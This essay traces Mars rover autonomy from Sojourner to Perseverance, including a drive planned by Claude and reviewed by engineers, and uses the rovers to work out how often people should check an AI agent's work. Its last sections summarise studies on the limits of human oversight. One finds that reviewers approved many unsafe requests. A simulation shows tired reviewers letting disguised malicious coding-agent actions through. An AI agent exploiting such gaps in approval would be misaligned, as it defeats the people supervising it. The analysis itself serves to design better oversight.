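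Engineers had seen the gyroscope drift in tests on Earth but could not find a replacement that suited the design and fitted the space. The daily correction did not help within a sol, so operators had to work around the drift. The sol 35 log contains advice to keep each Move to half a metre or less. Choosing destinations could still become "cumbersome and lengthy", as Wilcox and Nguyen put it, especially when the rover had to place its spectrometer on a rock.

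Operators turned the gyroscope off after sol 49, so the rover had to calculate its turns from the wheel counts. NASA's planners wrote that they would drive without the gyroscope on sol 52 "to give odometers their big chance". In case the rover missed its approach to a rock called Half Dome, they made the ten hours of spectrometer measurements scheduled for sol 54 conditional on the instrument first making contact with the rock.

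### Getting off Wedge

Sojourner had trouble leaving Wedge, a rock at the edge of the Rock Garden. The rover placed its spectrometer on Wedge around sol 37, and its next target was a rock called Shark. The team wrote a drive to Shark for sol 43, the day of the spacecraft reset, and, according to NASA (1997), planned an identical one for sol 44. A picture from the end of that sol, NASA's *Sojourner at "Wedge"*, shows the rover with its left front wheel up against the side of Wedge.

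Sojourner's limits on tilt and suspension flex kept it from climbing too high, but they could also stop it from climbing down when a wheel was propped on a rock. The operators solved this by marking working sensors as failed so that the software would ignore them.

In the plan for sol 44, NASA's planners switched off two of Sojourner's three accelerometers and all its suspension sensors for a first turn and a move of 53 centimetres. They switched one accelerometer and two suspension sensors back on for the next move, of 45 centimetres, and the last suspension sensor for the waypoint drive to Shark.

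When that drive left the rover still touching Wedge, they tried again on sol 45, with the same sensors off for the first move. NASA's planners described the aim as to "escape gravity well of Wedge". NASA's public description said that the rover would drive toward Shark "and hopefully far far far away from Wedge".

The team had no uplink on sol 46. When the planners wrote the commands for sol 47, they did not know whether the sol 45 sequence had started. If it had not, the rover was still on Wedge and needed the same drive. If it had, the rover had probably moved away, and repeating the drive could be dangerous. A Move command starts from wherever the rover is, so the rover might have driven over ground nobody had checked, with most of its tilt and suspension sensors off.

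The planners gave the sol 47 commands the same identification numbers as the sol 45 commands. According to NASA's log, this was to prevent a duplicate drive if the sol 45 sequence had been activated. Presumably the rover skipped any command with the same number as one it had already carried out. The planners had taken the same precaution on sol 44, in case the sol 43 commands had arrived despite the reset.

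Programmers call an instruction idempotent if sending it twice has the same effect as sending it once. The numbering made the whole drive idempotent, so the team could repeat an order without knowing what had happened to the first one. The same uncertainty arises when a person approves an AI agent's action, the connection drops and the agent asks again. By sol 52, the rover was parked beside Shark.

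Each override applied only to a particular move, and operators had a picture of how the rover was standing. The overrides were still risky, because during the first move the rover would have been much less able to detect that it was tipping over. On sol 35, operators had gone further and switched off all three accelerometers and the suspension sensors while the rover backed half a metre out of the spot where the sol 33 drive had stopped.

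They could not count on an independent view of such a move from the lander's camera either, even when it was only a few metres away. The engineers who analysed the rover's data asked for pictures during waypoint drives, especially over rough ground. The planners replied that the lander team set its camera schedule many days before anyone wrote the rover's commands. The schedule allowed at most one series of pictures of the moving rover per sol, and sometimes none.

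### The loss of contact

On sol 80, NASA sent the rover a patch to its primary contingency sequence, the stored commands that would keep it in place after a long time without contact (NASA, 1997). Contact ended three sols later.

The lander's final data transmission arrived at 10:23 UTC on 27 September, according to NASA's *Sojourner Rover View of Pathfinder Lander* (1997). Sojourner had finished measuring a rock called Chimp when the team last heard from it. JPL had been planning the rover's longest journey, a 50-metre trip around the lander with exercises in hazard avoidance. Mishkin (1997) drew up a plan for a sol 85 drive that would have ended about seven metres from where the rover stood, but the team could not send it.

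On 1 and 6 October, controllers picked up a plain carrier signal from the lander's auxiliary transmitter. The lander was evidently still working in some form, but the signal carried no data on its condition. Controllers suspected that its battery had failed and that it was getting too cold. They tried for months to restore contact, and the mission formally ended on 10 March 1998.

The log index lists the rover's primary contingency sequence as triggered on sol 86 and the extended one as triggered on sol 92. Nobody had received any data from the rover since sol 83, so the planners must have worked out these dates from its timers and the last commands it had received, although the entries read like observations. For sol 86, Mishkin even gives a time of about noon and the rover's position to the nearest millimetre.

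JPL's November announcement has the same problem. In it, JPL guessed that the rover was circling near the lander and said that it had gone into contingency mode on 6 October, but also said that the rover's health and status were unknown. Sojourner may have carried out both contingency sequences as designed, or it may have stopped working before the first one was due. The end of the mission is therefore no evidence that the sequences worked.

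In a plan for sol 97, Mishkin entered question marks for the rover's position and left the driver's name blank. The extended sequence allowed driving, so if the rover had run it, the last measured position, near Chimp, was probably out of date.

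## How later Mars rovers divided decisions between Earth and the vehicle

NASA's later rovers worked under the same kind of signal delay as Sojourner, which Biesiadecki and colleagues put at 8 to 42 minutes for a round trip. People still sent them commands about once a sol, but the rovers could drive farther on each set of commands. Sojourner averaged about two metres per driving sol. On 19 June 2025, Perseverance drove 411.7 metres in one sol, steering itself for 403 of them.

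Much of that difference comes from the time a rover needed to check the ground ahead. On the early rovers, each look used up driving time, so operators limited how often the rovers looked and did much of the checking themselves. The communication delay stayed the same, so it doesn't explain the difference.

### Choosing how Spirit and Opportunity would drive

The rovers Spirit and Opportunity landed on Mars in January 2004. Each sol, their drivers chose among several ways of driving. In directed driving, the drivers wrote out the path as a series of arcs and turns, and the rover followed it without examining the ground ahead. In autonomous navigation, or AutoNav, the rover took stereo pictures, mapped nearby hazards and chose its next move from dozens of possible arcs and turns.

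A third capability, visual odometry, let the rover track its position by comparing pictures taken before and after a short step, at most about 60 centimetres, to measure how far it had moved. Sojourner had no similar capability. When a wheel spins in sand, dead reckoning counts the spinning as progress, but the rocks stay in the same place in the pictures.

Visual odometry did not detect obstacles, and AutoNav by itself did not notice slipping. A rover could run both, but very slowly.

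| Way of driving | What the rover checked | Speed in metres an hour |
|---|---|---|
| Directed | Tilt, motors and suspension, but not the ground ahead | Up to 124 |
| AutoNav | The shape of the ground ahead | 10 to 36 |
| Visual odometry | Its own movement | Up to 10 |
| AutoNav with visual odometry | Both | 6 |

The rovers' 20-megahertz computers often needed two or three minutes to process one pair of pictures, and limits on energy and temperature typically left only one and a half to two hours for driving each sol. Biesiadecki and colleagues give the example of a 70-metre drive in which directed driving might cover the first 50 metres in 25 minutes and AutoNav the last 20 in an hour. Using AutoNav all the way would take two to seven hours. With both kinds of checking, the drive could take 12 hours, or six to eight sols' worth of driving time.

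On level ground, drivers usually planned a directed drive as far as they could see clearly and let AutoNav continue from there. On the firm plains where Spirit landed, the directed part could be up to 70 metres long. Beyond that, drivers could not reliably make out rocks in the pictures, and a slight rise could hide several metres of ground.

On sol 109, Spirit was coming down from the rim of a crater and had to drive over a horizon 50 metres away. Nobody on Earth had seen the ground beyond it, so the only way to keep going was to use AutoNav, the rover's autonomous navigation software. Pictures taken afterwards showed that Spirit had steered around large rocks.

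On slopes, drivers usually left AutoNav off. The rovers always slipped there, so they needed visual odometry, and adding AutoNav would have roughly doubled the driving time. Without AutoNav, the rover could track its position but could not detect new obstacles, so the drivers marked the hazards they could see as keep-out zones, which the rover had to halt before entering. They could also order a guarded move, in which the rover followed the path from Earth but stopped if its own map showed a hazard. On sol 147, a guarded move kept Spirit from driving into a rock.

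Directed driving was fast on Mars but slow to prepare. In the first months, people needed up to ten hours to write a drive of 20 to 40 metres, though later they could often write one of more than 100 metres in two to four hours. AutoNav needed less human planning, but the rover's driving time was usually scarcer than the drivers' working time, so the team put in the extra hours to plan directed drives. With an AI agent, the supervisor's time is normally scarcer than the agent's.

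Spirit and Opportunity had a command language that, unlike Sojourner's, allowed instructions of the form "if this, do that, otherwise do something else". To approach a rock on a slope, for example, drivers might write several 30-centimetre steps that ran only if the rover was more than 1.3 metres from the target, followed by 10-centimetre steps that ran only if it was still more than 1.1 metres away. The plan people approved could also include a response to an unseen hole. If Opportunity's suspension flexed too far, the rover would back up several metres and continue with AutoNav.

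By May 2005 the two rovers had driven more than 2,700 metres with autonomous hazard avoidance, far more than Sojourner, whose operators had left much of its autonomy unused. The two rovers' total driving distance passed ten kilometres later that year.

### Sand that neither people nor software could judge

AutoNav detected hazards by their shape, such as rocks, steps and steep slopes. It could not recognise soft ground. People could often tell sand from rock by sight, but they could not always predict how well the wheels would grip. On sol 399, Spirit's wheels turned without moving it forward on a 16-degree slope. A few metres further on, the rover lost only 20 percent of its motion to slip on a 19-degree slope that looked the same.

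Opportunity had crossed many small sand ripples before sol 446, when its wheels sank more than halfway into one. *Mars Curiosity Rover Mobility Trends During the First Seven Years* (Rankin, Maimone and colleagues) reports that the rover dug itself in after about 45 metres of commanded motion and that getting it out took more than five weeks. Since then, JPL's engineers have relied mainly on visual odometry to stop rovers before they get stuck.

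A slip check had already proved useful to Spirit's drivers. On sol 339 a potato-sized rock jammed in one of the rover's wheels, and removing it took a week of cautious movements. When Spirit reached similar ground more than 100 sols later, the drivers told it to measure slip and stop if it bogged down. It stopped on sol 454 after slip passed 90 percent, with several rocks about to fall into the wheels. Biesiadecki and colleagues count this ability to learn from one example as a main strength of human planning. Drivers could change their command sequences within days, while changing the rover's software took months or longer.

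None of this kept Spirit from sinking into the ground at a place called Troy on 1 May 2009. The team tried for eight months to free it, according to Rankin and colleagues, but failed, and Spirit never drove again.

People on Earth had planned and sent that drive, as they had all of Spirit's drives. Their approval could protect the rover only from dangers they could recognise, and they often could not recognise soft ground. AutoNav could not recognise it either, so the drive does not show that Spirit should have had more freedom. The rover's condition probably mattered too. The motor of its right front wheel had failed, and the wheel then acted "something like an anchor", as Rankin and colleagues put it, so a mistake that a healthy rover might have survived could be permanent for Spirit.

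### Curiosity's limits came from its plans

Curiosity landed in August 2012. On 27 August 2013, it used AutoNav for the first time on ground that nobody could confirm was safe. In a test the week before, it had plotted part of its own route, but only within an area that its operators had already judged safe, according to JPL's *NASA’s Mars Curiosity Debuts Autonomous Navigation*.

How autonomous Curiosity seems depends on what one counts. Rankin and colleagues report that it used some form of visual odometry for over 88 percent of its driving in its first seven years, but that figure measures how often the rover checked its movement, not who chose the path. Only 33.2 percent of its attempted drives included any driving to waypoints; people wrote the rest entirely as arcs and turns. AutoNav was one of four ways to drive to a waypoint, so at most a third of the drives could have used it. IEEE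 Spectrum's *Perseverance Smashes Autonomous Driving Record on Mars* (2026), drawing on a study by JPL engineers, puts AutoNav's share of the distance driven at about 6.2 percent.

Speed and wheel damage both affected how drivers used Curiosity's autonomy. The rover had to stop to process its pictures, and each use of visual odometry took 47 seconds on average. Around sol 490, the team discovered that small, sharp rocks fixed in the ground were tearing the wheels' thin metal skin. Drivers worried about wheel wear sometimes preferred a guarded move, because AutoNav might find a new path over ground they had not inspected.

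Curiosity's operators set limits on tilt and suspension angles at which the rover would stop itself. Before driving, they simulated the drive on a three-dimensional model of the terrain, noted the greatest angles the rover should meet, and typically set the limits slightly above those values. On sol 472, for example, the simulation predicted a tilt of no more than 8 degrees, the limit was 12, and the rover stopped when it reached 12.3.

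The 12.3-degree tilt was a sign that the drive no longer matched the plan, either because the rover had drifted off course or because the terrain model was wrong. The tilt itself was not dangerous, since Curiosity can tilt to 45 degrees without tipping over. An AI agent could have similar limits. If an approved plan should change about five files, the agent could stop at the tenth, even though changing ten files is not dangerous in general.

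Curiosity attempted 738 drives in the seven years and completed 622. The other 116 ended early or never started, 63 of them because of limits and checks related to driving. The rover still covered 91.7 percent of the distance its operators had planned. They had predicted 29 of the 116 interruptions, and most of those 29 came from a time limit they had set to leave the rover time for its other work.

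After most unplanned stops, further driving commands failed until people reviewed the problem and cleared the error. They cleared 81 percent of the errors within one or two sols, though one investigation took 12. Because most stops were short, the operators could set fairly tight limits.

Curiosity's team sometimes loosened a limit after it had stopped the rover. On sol 2086, the rover halted with 64.8 percent slip while climbing over rocks. The team raised the limit for a single reading to 90 percent and tried again the next sol, but slip reached 98.7 percent and the rover made no progress. On sol 2089 it backed up a metre and took another route. The team had misjudged the obstacle, but the new limit was low enough to stop the rover before the mistake became serious.

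### How much of Perseverance's driving is autonomous?

Perseverance has four main drive modes. *Roving on the Edge*, by Maimone, Verma and colleagues, gives the distance driven in each through sol 1710 (11 December 2025).

| Mode | What the rover does | Metres | Share of driving |
|---|---|---|---|
| AVOID_ALL | Maps the ground and steers around hazards and keep-out zones | 31,857 | 75.28% |
| UNGUARDED | Follows the path from Earth and ignores any map it makes | 9,911 | 23.42% |
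| GUARDED | Follows the path from Earth but stops if its map shows a hazard in the way | 257 | 0.61% |
| AVOID_KOZ | Steers around keep-out zones only | 0 | 0% |

*Robotic Operations During Perseverance's First Extended Mission* (Verma, Maimone and colleagues) puts the autonomous share of driving at over 90 percent because it counts three kinds of driving as autonomous. As of sol 1265, AVOID_ALL, the mode in which the rover avoids hazards by itself, made up 75.08 percent of the distance. GUARDED driving added 0.61 percent, and UNGUARDED driving during which the rover also mapped the terrain added 15.31 percent, for a total of 91 percent.

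During that 15 percent, the rover analysed the ground but followed the path from Earth whatever the analysis found. The higher figure is a fair measure of how much ground the software examined. The 75 percent is more useful for a comparison with approval, because only in that portion of the driving could the rover leave the path people had given it. The abstract of *Autonomous robotics is driving Perseverance rover's progress on Mars* is more carefully worded, reporting that AutoNav "evaluated" 88 percent of the 17.7 kilometres driven in the first Martian year.

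Even in AVOID_ALL, people made the larger decisions by choosing the waypoints and marking the keep-out zones. JPL's *Autonomous Systems Help NASA’s Perseverance Do More Science on Mars* describes how planners mapped the general route through Snowdrift Peak, a boulder field about half a kilometre wide, and AutoNav found the way between the boulders. Sojourner's designers had intended the same division of labour over much shorter distances.

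The rover could also drive for more than a day without human review. According to the same abstract, its longest drive without review was 699.9 metres, and the farthest it had driven in a single day at the time was 347.7 metres. Two days at that distance would total only 695.4 metres, so the longer drive must have taken at least three days.

Perseverance's operators could delegate this much largely because doing so no longer slowed the rover down. A second computer with a special-purpose chip processes the pictures in milliseconds while the rover drives. Through sol 1710, the rover averaged about 93 metres an hour in AVOID_ALL and 82 in UNGUARDED. The two modes were used on different ground, so these figures don't prove that autonomous driving is faster, but it evidently slows the rover very little. Verma and colleagues say the team often chooses it because the speeds are similar. On Spirit,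 the most careful way of driving had taken about twenty times as long as the least careful.

According to IEEE Spectrum, the software ranks about 1,700 possible paths, typically within six metres of the rover, and runs its most demanding collision check on only a handful of the best.

JPL's engineers differ somewhat on how much of the change speed explains. One of them, Rieber, told SpaceNews that planners still "micromanage" a drive when they can, because people are better at complex decisions such as planning a path. In McKinsey's *Mars exploration pushes the boundaries of AI*, Vandi Verma argues that drivers have become willing to let the rover choose because it often does better than their own optimised plans. She says people see the scene only from where the drive starts, while the rover gathers more information as it moves. Both can be right, because people have the advantage over ground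 they can see well, and that advantage shrinks with distance.

People also set numerical limits on their trust. When Perseverance landed, its software rejected any path with a tilt above 16 degrees. Engineers had derived this limit from the worst performance of a test rover in pure sand. It caused little trouble for three years. Then, from 20 March to 24 May 2024, the rover crossed steeper and rockier ground where AutoNav could not find an acceptable path, and people had to direct every drive.

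The engineers responded by changing commands, limits and in some cases the software. They ran many randomised simulations before raising the permitted tilt. Another update reached the rover in August 2025, before the team had finished testing it, because other engineers had taken motors from the test rover on Earth for a durability study. Managers allowed the update on condition that any new driving features that could be switched off stayed off until their tests were complete. The team could therefore install a feature while withholding permission to use it, which is better than having to decide both at once.

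Even after hazard avoidance improved, rovers were still limited by uncertainty about their position. Small errors in visual odometry add up, and a rover that is unsure where it is cannot safely drive close to a keep-out zone. People had to correct Sojourner's position, but Perseverance can now correct its own by matching pictures of its surroundings to a map made from orbit.

The rover first did this in full on 2 February 2026, after an autonomous drive of 159 metres. The matching processor has faulty memory, so the rover repeats the calculation and accepts the answer only if two results agree, normally to within 10 centimetres. A memory error made the first run fail. The next two gave identical results, and the rover adopted the position without waiting for Earth. Repeating the calculation guards against random memory faults, but an error in the map would presumably affect every run in the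 same way. The rover still relies partly on outside evidence to establish its position, but a person no longer has to examine that evidence each day.

### One check every 20 metres

Late in 2024, Perseverance climbed toward the rim of Jezero Crater and reached ground so smooth that visual odometry could not find enough features to follow. The method had worked 99.83 percent of the time over the mission. On this stretch of about 75 metres it failed 34 times, 42 percent of all its failures through sol 1710.

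The rover stopped early on sols 1339 and 1342 because its rules required it to stop after repeated visual odometry failures. On sol 1342, visual odometry failed 21 times in 50 metres. Stopping was cautious, but the team learned nothing new from it. Under the same rule, the next drive would probably have ended early too.

For sol 1347, the planners replaced the standard response to these failures with one that required visual odometry to succeed only once every 20 metres. Maimone and colleagues explain that this distance came from the rover's mechanical design specifications, according to which it could still free itself after spinning its wheels for 20 metres without moving forward. The ground had also been firm on the previous sols, so the team thought the rover was unlikely to sink.

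Visual odometry failures continued for the first 26 metres of the drive. The rover did not stop, so at least one attempt in that stretch presumably succeeded. It then reached ground with more features, where visual odometry worked normally again.

The planners based the interval between checks on how long the rover could go wrong before the damage became permanent, rather than on how often visual odometry was likely to fail or how many stops they would tolerate. If the rover had begun to spin its wheels just after a successful check, the next check would still have come in time to get it out.

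The 20-metre interval predates Perseverance. Curiosity had a mode called Slip Check that measured slip at the same interval, and Rankin and colleagues say that the engineers based it on how deeply they were willing to bury the wheels. In the same passage, they mention Opportunity's 45 metres of commanded motion into the sand ripple. Opportunity took five weeks to get out, so a sensible interval has to account for how long a recovery would take as well as whether it is possible. Curiosity used Slip Check on only three sols in its first seven years, and its drivers preferred more frequent checks when these were available.

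For someone supervising an AI agent, the equivalent is the amount of work since the last check that could still be reversed if it all turned out to be wrong. An agent editing files under version control could go a long way between checks because every earlier copy survives, but an agent sending emails could not go past the first one. Turning this into a formula depends on knowing what can be undone. JPL had specifications and test rovers for that, and still added its own judgement about how firm the ground was.

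### The drives that Claude planned

In all these cases, people planned the route and the rover worked out the details. On 8 and 10 December 2025, an AI model planned the route instead, and people reviewed it.

JPL's engineers first gave Claude information from their years of driving Mars rovers. The model then analysed orbital images and slope data to identify features such as bedrock, boulder fields and sand ripples. According to Anthropic, it built the path in ten-metre segments, criticised its own work and revised the waypoints. It wrote the commands in Rover Markup Language, a format JPL had developed for Spirit and Opportunity.

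The engineers ran the commands through a "digital twin", a simulated copy of the rover that they also use for ordinary drives. According to JPL's *NASA’s Perseverance Rover Completes First AI-Planned Drive on Mars* (2026), they verified over 500,000 telemetry variables (values of the kind the rover reports about itself) to make sure the instructions were compatible with the rover's software. Anthropic adds that the simulation projected the rover's positions and predicted hazards along the route.

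The number of variables is a poor measure of the check's quality, because half a million variables can all look right in a simulation whose terrain is wrong, as Curiosity's stop on sol 472 suggests. A simulation tests whether a plan works in the modelled world, so someone still has to check whether the model matches the real ground.

The engineers changed Claude's route after comparing it with ground-level pictures that Claude had not seen. In the narrow corridor between sand ripples, they divided the route more finely than Claude had. Anthropic gives this as an example of the "minor changes" that the plans needed, but does not list them all.

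JPL's description is harder to reconcile with this. JPL says that the AI used the same imagery and data as human planners, and that the route was produced "without the input of human route planners". The first statement may refer only to the orbital data. If Anthropic's account is right, the second is true of the draft but not of the route that the team sent to Mars. This discrepancy matters because reviewers who had seen only the orbital images would have been less likely to find the problem.

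Perseverance drove 210 metres on the first day and 246 on the second, when the drive took two and a half hours. A picture published by NASA shows that the rover's path on the second day closely followed the planned one. JPL's animation of the same drive shows the rover choosing among possible paths as it went, so its own hazard avoidance added a safeguard beyond Claude's plan and the human review.

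This is the closest parallel on Mars to batch approval of an AI agent's work, because a model proposed a complete plan, software tested it, and people could change or reject it before the rover carried it out.

The two drives show that the procedure can work, but they are too few to show how reliable it is. A planner whose routes failed one time in four would still complete two drives in a row more than half the time. The drives also tested Claude's waypoints only after review, so they don't show how the waypoints would have fared without it. The rover might have passed safely between the ripples on the original route, but nobody tested that route.

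The drives also do not show how the review would hold up as a routine. They were the first drives on another planet that an AI had planned, so the engineers had every reason to examine them closely. The engineers estimate that using Claude would halve the time needed to plan a route. That would help a team that lost 25 members between September 2024 and December 2025 and had the budget to replace only 40 percent of them. If the saved time comes from drawing the route, people can spend as long as before on checking it, but if it comes from checking less, they may miss another pair of sand ripples.

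## Calculating how much to approve at once

How much a person should approve at once depends on how much time and effort an approval takes and how much harm an unnoticed error would do. Engineers recorded Sojourner's speed, step length and communication rates, so we can calculate how long its drives would have taken if Earth had approved every step.

### Approving every step from Earth

On a waypoint drive, Sojourner stopped by default after every 6.5 centimetres, so a 10-metre drive had about 154 steps. Suppose operators had to approve each one, and a question and its answer took 25 minutes, roughly the middle of the range for the mission. Waiting would take 154 × 25 = 3,850 minutes, or about 64 hours. Driving would take 25 minutes at the speed NASA gives, or about 10 seconds per step.

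Approving several steps at once reduces the number of waits. The total is the driving time plus 25 minutes for each approval:

| Steps per approval | Approvals needed | Total time |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 154 | 64.6 hours |
| 10 | 16 | 7.1 hours |
| 77 | 2 | 75 minutes |
| 154 | 1 | 50 minutes |

Approving ten steps at a time instead of one saves more than 57 hours, and approving the whole drive at once saves only about six more.

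William Ferrell and Thomas Sheridan at MIT studied the same problem in the 1960s, with people operating a remote mechanical hand through a delay of a few seconds. The operators could not steer continuously, because they saw only where the hand had been a few seconds earlier. They made a move, waited to see the result and then moved again, so a task took about as long as it would have without the delay, plus one delay for each wait. Ferrell and Sheridan later proposed supervisory control, in which the person gives the remote machine a goal, such as a waypoint, that it can reach using its own sensors.

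Those operators waited because they needed to see what had happened. Requiring approval for every step would impose the wait even when the next step was obviously safe.

The figure of 64 hours also assumes contact around the clock. The planned communication period of seven hours a sol had room for 16 complete exchanges of 25 minutes, so the drive would have taken ten sols at about one metre a sol, compared with Sojourner's average of about two metres per driving sol. The signal delay alone would not have ruled out step-by-step approval, but the exchanges would have used up the whole communication period.

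### Sending the commands and the pictures

A sequence of 300 commands would take only 96 seconds to send, even at the command link's 250 bits per second, so the slow link was not the main obstacle. This assumes 10 bytes per command, or 24,000 bits in total.

The 10 bytes are an assumption, because NASA's command dictionary mentions a size limit for a sequence but doesn't specify it. The number of commands is better documented. NASA's *Rover Telemetry Summary* for sol 68 covers commands 18002 to 18353, which makes 352 if the numbering has no gaps. The summary for sol 77 covers 265 on the same basis, and the one for sol 72 covers 95.

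| Sol | Commands | Time the sequence was to cover | Sending time at 250 bits per second | At 125 bits per second |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 72 | 95 | 25 hours | 30 seconds | 61 seconds |
| 77 | 265 | 51 hours | 85 seconds | 170 seconds |
| 68 | 352 | 126 hours | 113 seconds | 225 seconds |

These times leave out the lander's own commands and any overhead on the link, but the estimate has a lot of room for error. Even if each command took 100 bytes and the link ran at the slower rate, the longest of the three sequences would have taken 38 minutes to send.

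Sending an approval to the rover would have taken less than a second, but the person giving it would have needed to see something first, and pictures are much larger than commands. According to NASA, a full picture from one of the rover's cameras had 484 rows of 768 pixels, and compression could shrink a black-and-white one by a factor of 4.9. At 8 bits per pixel, the compressed picture would have been about 607,000 bits, which would have taken nearly 4 minutes to reach Earth through a 70-metre dish and 17 minutes through a 34-metre one. One picture for each of the 154 steps would have added between 10 and 43 hours to the drive, depending on the dish.

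### Which limit was binding

The drive's length in sols depends on how often the team can send commands, not on signal delay or bandwidth. On the real schedule of one uplink per sol, with each uplink approving one step, the 10-metre drive would take 154 sols, nearly twice as long as the rover worked on Mars. Removing the signal delay or allowing unlimited bandwidth would not shorten it, but sending commands 16 times a sol would cut it to ten sols.

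The scarce resource was therefore the opportunity to send commands. JPL's uplink log supports this, since it lists a second planning report for only two sols, 2 and 6.

The signal delay between Earth and Mars was the limiting factor only in emergencies, when more frequent uplinks would not have let anyone on Earth stop the rover in time.

### A simple interval between checks

If opportunities to check are scarce, people need to decide how to space them. *When Should Users Check?* (Zhou, Roy and colleagues, 2025) points out that engineers have long calculated inspection intervals for railway tracks and factories. The calculation below is an illustration, and its numbers do not come from any real rover or agent.

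Suppose a person checks a machine's work every k steps. Each check costs c. Each step has a chance p of introducing an error, and each later step loses w until a check finds the error.

Checking costs c/k per step. A block of k steps contains about pk errors on average. An error falls, on average, halfway through the block, so about k/2 steps follow it. The expected loss is therefore pk × wk/2 for the block, or pwk/2 per step. Adding the two gives

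cost per step = c/k + pwk/2

The first part shrinks as the interval grows and the second part increases. Setting the derivative to zero shows that the total is least when the two are equal, at

k = √(2c/(pw))

With c = 25, p = 0.01 and w = 1, k is √5,000, or about 71. The cost is then about 0.71 per step, compared with 25 for checking after every step.

The interval doesn't need to be exact, because checking twice or half as often as the formula recommends raises the total loss from checks and errors by only 25 percent. Because the formula takes a square root, a machine that makes a hundredth as many errors can go only ten times as long between checks.

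At these values, the derivation overstates the damage from errors. A block of 71 steps has a fair chance of containing more than one error, and the formula counts damage from each one, although a second error does no harm to work that is already spoiled. Counting only the first error in each block moves the best interval to about 96 steps. Using 71 instead raises the combined burden of checks and wasted work by only about 3 percent, so the simple formula is good enough. A lot of work is wasted at either interval. With a check every 71 steps, about 20 of those steps come after an error on average. The interval is best only because checks in this example are so burdensome.

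For AI agents, measured approval times give a starting estimate of how long a check takes. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) reports median decision times of 16 to 39 seconds per approval, depending on the interface. If 1 percent of an agent's steps introduce an error and each wasted step takes 10 seconds, the formula gives a check every 18 to 28 steps. This values a second of the agent's time the same as a second of the person's, which most people would dispute. Valuing the person's time more highly would lengthen the interval between checks.

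The same participants approved between 24 and 55 percent of unsafe requests, so a check doesn't always find the error. If a check finds an error with probability d, the error goes undetected for an average of 1/d − 1 further blocks, and the best interval k becomes √(c/(pw(1/d − 1/2))). With the original numbers and checks that catch half of all errors, k falls from 71 to 41. Less reliable checks therefore have to be more frequent, but if frequent checks are what made the person unreliable, adding more could make them miss more errors.

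### Harm that a later check cannot undo

The formula assumes that an error does its damage gradually and that finding it stops the loss. Deleting the only copy of a file causes the whole loss, D, at once, and a check ten steps later cannot recover any of it.

With such an error, the loss per step is c/k + pD. The second term no longer depends on k, so the loss is lowest if no one ever checks. This result holds only for checks made after the act, which are useless against this kind of error, so the check has to come before the act.

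Asking for approval before an act is worthwhile if the chance that the act is wrong (p), times the harm, times the chance that the reviewer notices, is greater than the cost of asking. With p = 0.01, a cost of 25 and a reviewer who notices every error, the harm has to exceed 2,500. If the reviewer notices only half the errors, it has to exceed 5,000. Unlike the interval calculation, this test applies to one act at a time, so somebody has to identify the irreversible acts in advance.

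Some damage can't be repaired once it goes too far, as with the wheel slip that prompted Perseverance's 20-metre check. In such cases, the interval from the formula must also be short enough that recovery is still possible, however low the average loss.

An agent's work usually mixes reversible and irreversible steps. A reviewer might therefore check a batch of edits every 20 or 30 steps, the interval the formula gives, and still require approval before each payment or permanent deletion.

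### A model of when users should confirm

Zhou and colleagues replace the fixed interval with a schedule. They first watched eight people supervise commercial agents on five tasks each, including booking travel and processing invoices. When a result looked wrong, people usually checked the record step by step from the start until they found the first bad step, told the agent how to fix it and waited while it redid the rest. The researchers call this confirmation, diagnosis, correction and redo.

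Their model estimates how long this cycle will take for each possible position of the next check. If the work is correct at that point, the estimate includes only the time to confirm it. If the work is wrong, the estimate also includes the time to inspect each step after the last verified one up to the error, correct the error and redo the work from there. The model weights each outcome by its probability and adds the shortest achievable time for the rest of the task. An algorithm works backward from the end of the task, where a check is compulsory, to find the set of checks with the shortest expected total time.

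The steps can have different chances of success, so the checks need not be evenly spaced. In one worked example, five steps have success rates of 70, 70, 90, 85 and 85 percent, and every confirmation, inspection and redone step takes one unit of time. Once the user has verified the first step, the best schedule has checks after the second, third and fifth, so the last two steps share a check.

The model rests on several assumptions:

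- An output is clearly right or wrong.
- After the first error, everything that follows is wrong too.
- The user does not know the task well and has to search from the last verified step.
- A step that the user has verified really is correct.

The last of these was already doubtful in the researchers' own observations. In 5 of the 40 trials, people failed to identify an error. Sometimes they had noticed something was wrong but expected the agent to fix it later.

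Zhou and colleagues tested the schedule by having 48 people supervise simulated agents, once with checks along the way and once with a single check at the end. The tasks were online shopping, image editing and a cooking game, with 8 to 16 steps and success rates of 87.5 to 93 percent per step. The scheduled checks cut the average time by 13.54 percent, from 265 seconds to 229, and 39 of the 48 people preferred them. Almost all of the benefit came when errors occurred early in the task, where the checks cut the time by about 29 percent. They saved about 2 percent when errors occurred in the middle and made the task 4.5 percent longer when errors occurred late.

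The average saving probably overstates the schedule's benefit. All the compared runs seem to have contained an error, but at those success rates about a third of real runs would have none, and extra checks would only slow them down. But an agent's first error is more likely to come early than late, which makes the checks more useful. The success rates also come from 2025 agents, and a more reliable agent would need fewer checks.

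Zhou and colleagues suggest that a system could estimate each step's success rate by counting successes and failures as it works, and space the checks accordingly. But if the user overlooks an error, the system may count the step as a success, raise its estimate and ask less often.

The model also measures every loss in time, so a wrong email and a wrong crop of a photograph would count the same if they took equally long to redo. The researchers acknowledge this and propose studying mandatory checks for high-stakes actions, regardless of the agent's estimated accuracy.

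### Reviewers who get tired

The calculation so far assumes the reviewer is equally careful at every check. In *Oversight Has a Capacity*, Turan (2026) instead simulates what happens when each request uses up some of the reviewer's attention. The study did not involve human reviewers.

In the simulation, an agent proposes actions and an automatic guard scores each one for risk from 0 to 100. The guard allows actions below a threshold and sends the rest to a human. The simulated reviewer catches every dangerous action during the first C reviews, where C is the reviewer's capacity. After that, the chance of catching one falls by 2 percentage points with each review until it reaches 20 percent, where it stays. As a formula, after ℓ reviews the reviewer's reliability is

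r = max(0.2, 1 − 0.02 × max(0, ℓ − C))

A dangerous action can therefore get through if the guard allows it without review, or if the guard sends it to a reviewer who is too tired to notice the danger.

Turan ran this on 125 actions by coding agents, chosen to be hard to judge, including ambiguous actions such as installing a software package and disguised malicious commands. Turan labelled 42 of them safe, 52 as needing approval and 31 as actions to block. Fixed rules scored the clear cases, and Anthropic's AI model Haiku scored the rest.

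| Reviewer's capacity | Safest share of actions to send | Danger that gets through at that share | Danger that gets through if the guard sends everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 reviews | 64% | 56% | 69% |
| 25 reviews | 64% | 42% | 57% |
| 50 reviews | 72% | 22% | 39% |

In all three cases, sending the reviewer every action was less safe than sending about two thirds of them. The size of the effect depends on numbers that Turan chose, including the rate at which the reviewer tires. The simulated reviewer never recovers within the 125 actions, although a real one could take a break. But it also starts out perfect, while real people make mistakes even when they are fresh.

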